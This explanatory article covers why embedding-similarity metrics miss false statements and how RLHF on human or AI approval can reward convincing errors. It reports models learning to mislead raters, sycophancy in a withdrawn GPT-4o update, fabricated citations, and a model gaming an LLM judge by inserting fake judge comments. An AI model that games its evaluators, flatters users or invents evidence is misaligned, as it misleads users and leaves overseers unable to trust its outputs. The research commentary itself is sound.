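Text can't be run against a test suite as code can, so developers often score it by how similar its embedding is to that of a reference answer or a source document. These scores are good at catching answers about the wrong subject but often miss false statements about the right one, because a wrong date, a wrong name or a missing "not" changes the embedding very little.

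### Why a false sentence can lie close to a true one

An embedding model learns from pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer. Training moves the embeddings of each pair closer together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. Texts with the same topic and similar wording therefore end up close together, whether or not they are true. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of Australia?" "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both Australian cities, so a model places them in much the same position relative to the question. Words with opposite meanings also tend to have similar embeddings, an effect that *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) describes as well documented.

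Some false statements do stand out. Marín had a non-expert answer questions from memory, without looking anything up, and paired the false answers with correct ones. One kind of false answer, about an American retirement account called a Roth IRA, invents a flat 15% tax on withdrawals but uses all the right financial vocabulary. Another, about the gene-editing method CRISPR, describes correcting the folding of proteins instead of cutting DNA, and so brings in words like "chaperones" and "refolding". Marín argues that the CRISPR answer is easier to detect because its vocabulary belongs to a different topic. If so, a similarity score will tend to catch people who are confused about the subject and miss those who know the terms but get a number wrong. (All 212 false answers came from one person, so other people's mistakes may look different.)

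A false answer can even be more similar to the question than a true one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Marín found that similarity to the question separated true answers from false ones with an AUC of 0.365. This means that in a pair of one true and one false answer, the false one was more similar to the question about 63% of the time. Marín attributes the pattern to how people wrote the dataset's answers, so reversing the score wouldn't turn it into a detector of false statements.

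Metrics that average over words, as CodeBERTScore does, also give an error less weight in a longer text. If a wrong word has a similarity of 0.8 to the right one and the rest match perfectly, the average is 0.98 for ten words and 0.998 for a hundred.

### BERTScore and translation

BERTScore, which CodeBERTScore later adapted to code, matches each token in a text to the most similar token in the reference. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed it to recognise paraphrases, which BLEU can miss. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference.

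Zhang and colleagues tested the metric on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, with strong results for the time. Across 16 systems translating from German to English, average BERTScore correlated at 0.999 with human judgements, compared with 0.971 for BLEU. The figures for Finnish to English were 0.998 and 0.973. Turkish was an exception, at 0.499 against BLEU's 0.657, but that test covered only five systems.

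These correlations are between averages for whole systems, which can track human judgements even if a wrong name barely changes the metric's score. Zhang and colleagues also reported that the metric agreed with people better than older metrics did on single sentences, but the people were rating translations. A correct translation must mean the same as the reference, whereas an open question may have many true answers with different meanings.

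### Negations and antonyms

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, used software to make small changes to short descriptions of programming tasks from Stack Overflow. They replaced words with synonyms or antonyms, or added or removed a negation, then scored each new version's similarity to the original.

| Measure | Synonyms | Negation | Antonyms | Unrelated text |
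|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (sentence embeddings) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| BLEU | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

BERTScore scored sentences with the opposite meaning higher than sentences with the same meaning. The BLEU row shows that the synonym versions shared far fewer words with the original than the negated versions did, so BERTScore seems to have depended more on how many words changed than on how the meaning changed. OpenAI's embeddings did a little better on antonyms but gave negated sentences almost the same score as synonyms.

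A high similarity score between a sentence and its negation can be appropriate. Someone searching for "disable security" would probably also want to see a page about enabling it. But the score is misleading when a developer uses it to measure whether two sentences agree.

BERTScore's scores fall in a narrow range, as CodeBERTScore's do, so its 0.82 for unrelated text is not as bad as it looks. Rescaling would again leave the order unchanged, with the negated version ahead. GPT-4o clearly separated synonyms from opposites. It strangely gave unrelated text 0.27, but gave it 0.00 in a later run of the same study.

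Nikiema and colleagues also report that replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two embeddings, improved results by 24% to 66%. These figures come from CodeBERT's embeddings of code, so they may not hold for text. "Improved" here means that programs that do different things got lower similarity scores, but programs that do the same thing also got lower scores.

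| Second program, compared with the first | Cosine | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour, with surface changes such as new names | 0.998 | 0.688 |
| Different behaviour after a small edit | 0.999 | 0.758 |
| Solves a different problem | 0.966 | 0.331 |

Euclidean distance made it much easier to recognise a program for a different problem, but the program with altered behaviour still scored higher than the equivalent one.

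For text, the choice made almost no difference. The sentence-embedding model in the earlier table gave altered sentences an average score of 0.82 with cosine similarity and 0.83 with Euclidean distance. This is what the mathematics predicts when a model scales every embedding to length 1. For two such embeddings a and b,

|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2a·b = 2 − 2cos(a, b)

so the distance ranks every pair exactly as the cosine does. Another measure, Jaccard similarity, lowered the scores of altered sentences by 20% to 25%. The comparison leaves out synonyms, so Jaccard may simply have lowered all the scores, as Euclidean distance did for code.

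### Invented biographies

A model can make more false statements in a longer text while staying on topic. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people, software tools, papers and other subjects. Each prompt gave a name and a brief context, such as a person's job and field, and asked for about 150 words, or "unknown" if the model did not recognise the name. An LLM judge compared each answer with a reference description. It counted the subject as recognised if the answer contained at least one specific true fact that the model could not have guessed from the prompt. A subject's NameRank is the share of models that recognised it.

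Li and Shi also measured the embedding similarity between each answer and the reference. It averaged 0.88 for the 84,518 answers that showed recognition and 0.80 for the 43,831 that did not, excluding refusals. The two groups overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate them. A made-up biography of a computer scientist usually discusses the right subfield because the prompt supplies it. The most extreme cases were confident, entirely invented biographies of little-known researchers with common names.

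This comparison only roughly separates true answers from false ones. An answer with one true fact and five false ones counts as recognition, while one that only repeats the prompt doesn't, even though it may contain nothing false. The labels also depend on the judge: in a sample of 538 answers, Gemini 3 Flash, the study's judge, labelled 57% as recognition, and GPT-5.1 labelled 42%. Some of the overlap may therefore come from debatable labels, but that doesn't explain why entirely invented biographies scored so high.

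### Detectors for unsupported answers

Many systems answer questions from documents they retrieve, and developers want to flag answers that the documents don't support. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested whether such answers can be detected by their similarity to the source documents, so the study is a test of faithfulness to those documents.

Sinha scored a set of known unsupported answers by how much each differed from its source, then chose the cut-off that about 95% of them exceeded. This method, called conformal prediction, ensures that the detector will catch about 95% of similar answers in future, however poor the score is. With a useless score, the detector does this by flagging nearly everything, so the false alarm rate shows whether it works.

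| Test set | Unsupported answers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | 96.5% | 50% |

The detector combined embedding similarity with two other scores. On HaluEval, the combined score averaged 0.332 for unsupported answers and 0.302 for sound ones, with a wide spread in both groups. Catching 95% of the unsupported answers required a cut-off of 0.060, and every sound answer scored above that, so the detector flagged them all. Embedding similarity alone also flagged every sound answer. In the test with swapped answers, where documents were paired with answers to different questions, the combined score averaged 0.493 for the swapped answers and 0.110 for the sound ones.

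HaluEval's creators prompted ChatGPT to produce its false answers, as Marín points out, although Sinha describes them as real model errors. A model asked for a believable wrong answer will probably stay close to the topic, so HaluEval may be unusually hard for a similarity score. RAGTruth is better evidence because its errors occurred in ordinary model output. Its 88% figure comes from only 65 sound answers, but even the low end of the 95% interval is 77%. The WikiBio figure is much less certain because only about 19 of the 238 biographies had no errors.

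An LLM judge did much better than embedding detection on HaluEval. GPT-4o-mini read the source and the answer and gave a one-word verdict. It wrongly flagged 7% of sound answers, but caught only 67% of the unsupported ones. Sinha estimated that an embedding detector set to catch the same 67% would wrongly flag about 78% of sound answers, which is worse than the 67% expected from flagging answers at random.

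Marín's results on HaluEval suggest that Sinha goes too far in concluding that embeddings cannot access the relevant information at all. Marín's score divides the angle between the answer and the question by the angle between the answer and the source. A ratio above 1 means the answer is closer to the source than to the question. The ratio averaged 1.18 for sound answers and 0.91 for false ones, and its AUC averaged 0.805 across five embedding models.

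That is a real improvement, but the ratio wouldn't make a good detector on its own. If the scores for true and false answers followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.805 that caught 95% of false answers would also flag about 67% of true ones. If it caught 67% of false answers, it would flag about 22% of true ones, three times the judge's rate. The ratio's performance may also be partly due to how HaluEval was made. Marín warns that false answers written to order carry traces of the instruction, and a detector may learn those traces instead. The ratio would also miss an answer that copied the source but changed a date, because the answer would stay close to the source.

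### A 28-fold difference

In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) compared similarity scores with human ratings of ten recent models. Forty-seven people rated how faithful each model's answers to 62 questions were to an expert's reference answer, from 1 (completely unfaithful) to 5 (completely faithful). The researchers converted each rating R into a deviation, (5 − R)/4, so a rating of 5 becomes 0% and a rating of 1 becomes 100%.

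Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average deviation of 47.0% and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, had 80.5%, a gap of 33.5 percentage points. They were only 1.2 points apart on an automatic similarity score, which the study reports as a 28-fold reduction in the gap. That score combined embedding similarity with word overlap, sentiment, length and grammar. On embedding similarity alone, Claude scored 0.833 and ChatGPT 0.808, a gap of 2.5 points, so the reduction was about 13-fold.

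Neither figure shows how much the metric missed, because scores can all fall within a narrow range and still rank the answers correctly. The correlations are more informative. Across the 620 combinations of model and question, embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.13 with deviation, so answers more similar to the reference tended to get slightly *worse* ratings. Similarity matched human ratings better when averaged by model, as BERTScore had with translation systems. The two models with the highest average similarity, Claude and then Gemini, were also the two that people rated most faithful. But Gemini's average was only 0.002 higher than that of Qwen, which had one of the worst human ratings.

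The ratings don't measure accuracy. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer could get a low rating if it made different points from the reference. ChatGPT's average was equivalent to a rating of about 1.8 out of 5, and it did no better on mathematics. Such low ratings are hard to explain by factual errors in a model as capable as GPT-5.2. The raters saw the answers without model names, but they had collected them from each model's website themselves, so they may have recognised some. The study is good evidence that similarity scores don't reproduce these ratings, but it can't show which of the two better tracks factual accuracy.

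### Where similarity helps

A similarity score can catch an answer to the wrong question with little computation. Sinha's detector had no false alarms on swapped answers, and in Nikiema and colleagues' study, unrelated text had sentence-embedding similarity scores below 0.2. If a shop's chatbot answers a question about delivery times with the refund policy, an embedding check should flag the answer.

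Sinha suggests using embeddings as a first filter and having an LLM check only the answers they flag. At the false alarm rate on RAGTruth, the filter would also flag nearly nine in ten sound answers, so it would save little checking. A looser cut-off that rejects only off-topic answers would be more practical, but the rest would still need checking.

Similarity also works well for questions with a short, known answer, if the metric gives enough weight to the answer itself. Kendre, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SMILE*, combine sentence similarity with a search for the key:

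1. Before the evaluation, a small language model rewrites the key as a full sentence. For the question "What is the Conversion Rate for Event?" and the key "8", it writes "The conversion rate of an event is 8".
2. The metric compares the embedding of the response with the embedding of that sentence.
3. It checks whether the key appears in the response (1 or 0), and finds the phrase in the response whose embedding is most similar to the key. The keyword score is the average of the two.
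4. The final score gives the sentence score a weight of 0.3 and the keyword score a weight of 0.7.

Suppose the key is "Canberra" and the response is "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The sentence score might be 0.95. The key doesn't appear in the response, and if "Sydney" has a similarity of 0.85 to "Canberra", the keyword score is 0.425. The total is then 0.58, too low to count as correct. If the response contained "Canberra", the total would be close to 1.

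Kendre and colleagues tested the metric, SMILE, on 225 responses to questions about text, images and video, which four of the authors had labelled as correct, incorrect or unclear. Its average correlation with their labels was 0.79, compared with 0.38 for BERTScore. GPT-4o as a judge reached 0.68 with the original answer keys and 0.78 with the rewritten ones. On a larger set of about 10,000 text answers, SMILE and GPT-4o were almost level, at 0.816 and 0.821. Because the labels on the 225 responses were judgements of correctness, the correlations with them are closer to a measure of accuracy than correlations with general quality ratings would be.

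It is less clear which part of SMILE accounts for the correlation. The paper's text identifies the keyword score as the most important part, but its table gives a correlation of 0.782 without the keyword score and 0.415 without the sentence score. The two rows are probably swapped, since an ordinary sentence-embedding metric averaged only 0.36 with the same rewritten keys. If so, SMILE succeeds mainly because it checks for the right answer in the response.

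The metric relies on a single key, so it is hard to extend to longer texts, which don't have one. It can also go wrong on short texts. For example, "The capital is Sydney, not Canberra" is false but would score close to 1 because it contains the key, "Canberra". Kendre and colleagues tested the metric only on short factual questions, and they warn that it can miss errors that depend on context because it doesn't take the source as input.

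### Checking one claim at a time

For longer texts, the main alternative is to split the text into separate claims and check each one. FActScore, a 2023 method used mostly on biographies, breaks a text into small factual statements and calculates the share that a knowledge source supports. Miroyan and colleagues checked citations in Search Arena in much the same way.

*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes a version that turns both the source and the answer into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Canberra, capital of, Australia). Precision and recall are then based on matching triples instead of average token similarities. An answer that names Sydney produces a triple with no match, so the error is as visible in a long text as in a short one. Readers can also use the unmatched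 triple to identify which claim is wrong.

The difficulty is splitting the text correctly. Take the sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911." It is false, because she won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911. But a program might split it into three claims: that Curie was born in Warsaw, that she won a Nobel Prize in Physics, and that she won a Nobel Prize in 1911. All three are true, so the false sentence would get a perfect score. Keeping "won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" as one claim would reveal the error.

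Malin and colleagues note that extraction can also miss complex or implicit information. The score depends on the source as well. If a biography mentions a prize that the source leaves out, the checker will find no support for the claim, but that doesn't show the claim is false. A simple share gives every claim equal weight, so an answer with nineteen harmless facts and one dangerously wrong dose would score 95%.

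A language model usually also decides whether the evidence supports each claim. A model that misses an error in a whole answer may find it when comparing one claim with one passage, but Sinha did not test this, and it would take many more calls to the model. Malin and colleagues found that LLM evaluators commonly correlate best with human judgement. That is a reason to prefer them to embeddings, but the human judges used as the standard can also miss false claims.

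## What happens when a model is trained on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more likely to give answers that people approve of, including wrong answers that they failed to catch. A widely cited experiment found that this training made a model's wrong answers more convincing without making the model more accurate. A reanalysis has since found serious faults in the experiment's training methods, so the results are better evidence about raters than about ordinary RLHF.

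### From ratings to a training score

Developers usually start RLHF with a model already trained on example answers. People rate its outputs or choose between pairs of them. Training requires far more judgements than people could make, so the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would judge an output. The first model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

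Wen and colleagues distinguish between true correctness, the human rating and the training score. Developers want true correctness but can rarely measure it on a large scale. The human rating comes from someone with limited time, and the training score comes from a reward model that approximates that rating. Only the training score directly changes the language model. If people miss a certain kind of error, the reward model will learn to give high scores to answers that contain it, and training will not discourage it.

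Developers normally penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. Under that standard objective, the ideal result of training has a simple form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use in their analysis:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 50% of the time, gives an obviously wrong answer 30% of the time, and gives a convincing wrong answer 20% of the time. Raters approve 80% of the correct answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 90% of the convincing wrong ones. Perhaps they approve the convincing wrong answers more often than the correct ones because the correct ones contain more hedges. The reward model's scores match these approval rates (0.8, 0.1 and 0.9).

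| Invented example | Before training | Moderate training (β = 5) | Strong training (β = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 60% | 25% |
| Obviously wrong | 30% | 1% | 0% |
| Convincing but wrong | 20% | 39% | 75% |
| Raters approve | 61% | 83% | 87% |
| False approval rate | 42% | 88% | 90% |

Moderate training raises approval by 22 points but correctness by only 10, so anyone who measured progress by approval would overestimate it. Strong training raises approval a little further and cuts correctness to half its starting level.

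The false approval rate doubles even though the raters behave exactly as before. They still catch nine in ten obvious errors, but the model now rarely makes them.

Convincing errors replace correct answers in this example only because they score higher. If both scored 0.8, strong training would remove the obvious errors, leaving 71% correct answers and 29% convincing errors. The model would be more accurate, and nearly all its remaining errors would be ones that raters tend to miss.

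Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a trait more common exactly when answers with that trait have a higher average value of e^(β × score) under the starting model. When β is large, a few answers with extremely high scores largely determine that average. A rare and very persuasive kind of error can therefore come to dominate the trained model's answers, even if errors of that kind score badly on average.

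### Raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues measured all three quantities on two tasks in an experiment published at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The questions came from a dataset called QuALITY, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. Most people would need roughly 15 minutes to read one in full, and the raters had three minutes. In the programming task, a model wrote Python solutions to problems from a collection called APPS. The raters had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

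| | Reading (QuALITY) | Programming (APPS) |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | Matches the answer chosen by three to five people with no time limit | Passes every test, 34 on average |
| Human rating | Verdict within 3 minutes | Verdict within 10 minutes |
| Training score | One of two reward models | Passes the two simplest tests |

The reading task had two reward models. One learned from 8,525 human judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the other learned general preferences from 38,716 Chatbot Arena votes. The programming task had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues used the two simplest tests instead.

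The raters for the reading task were 35 native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience rated the programs. Both groups had passed a training round, in which the researchers removed people who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. The raters didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and none of them saw the same question twice.

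Reading raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. Programming raters earned $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one with full confidence, and $2 for "unsure". A programming rater who flipped a coin and claimed full confidence would therefore earn $5 on average, more than the $2 for admitting uncertainty. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" and warn against reading the confidence levels as real probabilities. The payments probably led to some careless approvals, but they were the same for outputs from before and after training, so they don't explain a change between the two.

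The reading task used Meta's Llama-2-7B and the programming task used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, both small models even for 2024. For each task, the raters judged both versions' answers to 250 questions.

| Task and training score | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
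| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In the first setting, the raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

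Raters approved 24 points more of the wrong answers there, but only 6 points more of all answers. If about half the answers were wrong, that alone would have raised overall approval by about 12 points, so the raters probably also approved fewer of the correct answers.

The error rate rose for 71% of the raters in the first setting, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few gullible raters don't account for the result. The raters didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

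Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the raters' comments suggest that it was more believable after training. On a question about how redirecting funds would affect open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of figures about national research spending. The rater replied that the statement and statistics showed the answer was correct. The untrained model also sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other, which raters noticed easily.

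In the programming task, incorrect programs from the trained model often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while those from the untrained model typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full test suite and the untrained model's passed 58%, but the rater recognized only the untrained model's program as incorrect. The trained model also divided its code into fewer functions, which made it harder to follow. The raters then relied more on their own simple tests, the kind that the training score had rewarded programs for passing.

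Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded true correctness instead of the imperfect scores. Correctness rose, and the false approval rate increased much less. This suggests that how persuasive wrong answers become depends on what reinforcement learning rewards. In the programming task, the raters also became better calibrated, meaning that their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

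The programming raters agreed with one another more than with the test results (0.63 against 0.49; see the opening section). A model trained to please one of these raters would therefore learn habits that also please the others, but only some of those habits would make its programs correct.

### What the reanalysis found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment, which they had planned to build on, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a reanalysis from December 2025 that later appeared on the ICLR 2026 blog track. Their first run reproduced the original pattern: the reading model's training score rose and its accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers. The released version of the starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

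They traced this to the training inputs. The code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, although the model could take about 4,000. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that the shortened version lacked the information needed to answer the question in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. The model could therefore usually only guess an answer and then argue for it.

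The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. Without the story, they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones, so a model that invented a good quotation would score as well as one that found a real one.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model, this time giving the full story to both the model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take much longer inputs. They also revised the reward model's instructions and had the model reason before answering, instead of answering first and then justifying the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the training score rose with it. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

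Chandna and colleagues then reintroduced the missing text problem and kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is good evidence that the model needed the stories to improve. However, accuracy did not fall as it had in their first run. They attribute the original reward hacking (raising the score without doing what the score is supposed to measure) entirely to the missing text. Their own test suggests that the change of model or instructions also mattered, because the reward hacking disappeared even with the text missing.

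Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking also required accuracy to fall, so a run with a rising score and flat accuracy would not count. Wen and colleagues' main claim, however, was that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. Chandna and colleagues did not collect new human ratings, which are the only way to show whether the corrected model's wrong answers were still unusually convincing.

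They also did not retrain the task-specific reading model or the programming model. The task-specific reward model was also missing the story, so the same objection applies to its results. The programming setup had milder faults. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. But it scored programs with real tests during training, so a program had to work on at least some inputs to earn a reward.

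### The reply, and what remains of the experiment

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional. People with little time cannot check a long document for every answer, so the researchers withheld the story to imitate that kind of supervision. They pointed out that they never instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. They also said that popular training software often shortens inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts.

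The argument about reward models is partly convincing, since a reward model trained on hurried ratings will also miss errors that require careful reading. But the raters in the human study could search the passage, while the reward models had no passage to search. The human judges in the earlier debate research that Wen and colleagues followed also had help, including a tool that marked which quotations appeared in the story.

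The reply is less convincing about the model's own inputs. A developer who wanted correct answers about a story would give the model the story, and would probably notice if it almost always answered "B". The original paper describes its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and does not mention that shortening the inputs made most of the questions unanswerable, though shortened inputs may be common.

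Even so, correctness rose in the control that rewarded it. If that control used the same shortened stories, the shortening limited what the model could learn but didn't prevent it from learning.

None of this changes how the raters judged the answers. They had relevant experience, access to the passage and a financial incentive to be right, yet they approved 41% to 47% of the reading model's wrong answers before training and 65% to 70% after. The experiment also shows that a model can learn to fool people from a score that rewards convincing arguments without checking them, but it is weak evidence that RLHF usually has this effect when the model and the reward model have the information they need.

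Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They distinguish paid annotators from users, and say the problem has already occurred in products trained on user feedback.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

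OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

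The pre-release checks mostly looked good. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the user results. It later called this the wrong decision.

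The release ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

User approval was part of both the training target and the test. If people like an answer because it agrees with them, a model trained on their approval will produce more answers like that and score better on a test based on approval. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

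This case involved a real product and real users, unlike the laboratory experiments, but it was much less controlled. OpenAI made several changes in the same update, and its account includes no results for the thumbs signal alone and no figures for factual accuracy. The case therefore shows that users can approve of behaviour the developer doesn't want in ordinary use, but not how many more false statements the model made.

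### When the reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score answers that agree with the user higher than accurate ones. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models.

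The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They scored the correction higher on the rest, so the human preferences they were trained on carry a good deal of information about accuracy.

They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user's mistake on prompts where the reward model scored agreement above correction, and less likely on prompts where it scored correction higher. More optimisation can therefore make a model more or less truthful, depending on which answers the reward model has learned to score highly for that kind of question.

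One explanation for the bias is that people prefer answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because a separate annotator may not share that person's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and arena votes both come from the person who wrote the prompt.

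They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of answers that agree with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. This requires a reliable way to detect the agreement during training. A model could also learn to evade the detector, for instance by endorsing the belief only indirectly.

### Citations that look like evidence

A hurried rater could also reward fabricated citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve saved versions of open models from different stages of training. The overall fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, and 56.7% after it.

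Asking for citations increased fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in their base models. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Length alone did not account for the increase, based on a separate condition in which the models were asked for a longer answer but not for sources.

Naboulsi also trained a scoring model only on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. Voters in Search Arena tended to prefer answers with more citations, including irrelevant ones, so a reward model trained on such votes could have a similar bias.

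This doesn't prove that rewards caused the fabrication. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, but the data did not show this. Post-trained models may instead fabricate more because they are better at following instructions, including instructions to provide sources they don't have. Naboulsi notes that a causal test would have to change the reward during training.

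### Experiments that change the reward

Several researchers ran that kind of test in 2026, though with maths problems instead of citations and LLM judges instead of human raters. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small models on a judge's approval and compared them with models rewarded for correct answers. In one problem, three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model wrote a fluent explanation but gave the total as 31 instead of 41 in the last line. The strongest judge accepted the answer, so the training rewarded the mistake.

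Once training had levelled off, the false approval rate was 47% to 54% with the strongest judge and 76% to 99% with the others. Training on the judges' approval did not improve the accuracy of the models' most likely answers. Rewarding correct answers instead raised that accuracy by 5.4 percentage points for the larger model (1.5 billion parameters), so that model could have learned more from a better reward. The smaller model did not clearly improve with either reward, so its flat accuracy may be unrelated to the judge.

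Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar problem with a much stronger model. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging whether each final answer was correct. They used the correct answers only to measure the results, not for training.

The model's accuracy rose at first, peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, much as in the invented example. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and correctness fell throughout. The model learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

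A person would probably not be fooled by a fake comment from the judge. But the model also used authoritative language and skipped steps without justification, which human raters might well miss. The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a weak evaluator, but the rate at which this happened does not apply to human raters.

Kenton and colleagues then had the same model also act as a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. With the critic, the judge's accuracy stayed roughly steady for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% without collapsing. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

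The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials, it won almost every time by writing very long criticisms, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the problem.

They also tried showing the judge two solutions at once, as an arena does with human voters, and rewarding the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's choice depended on more than correctness.
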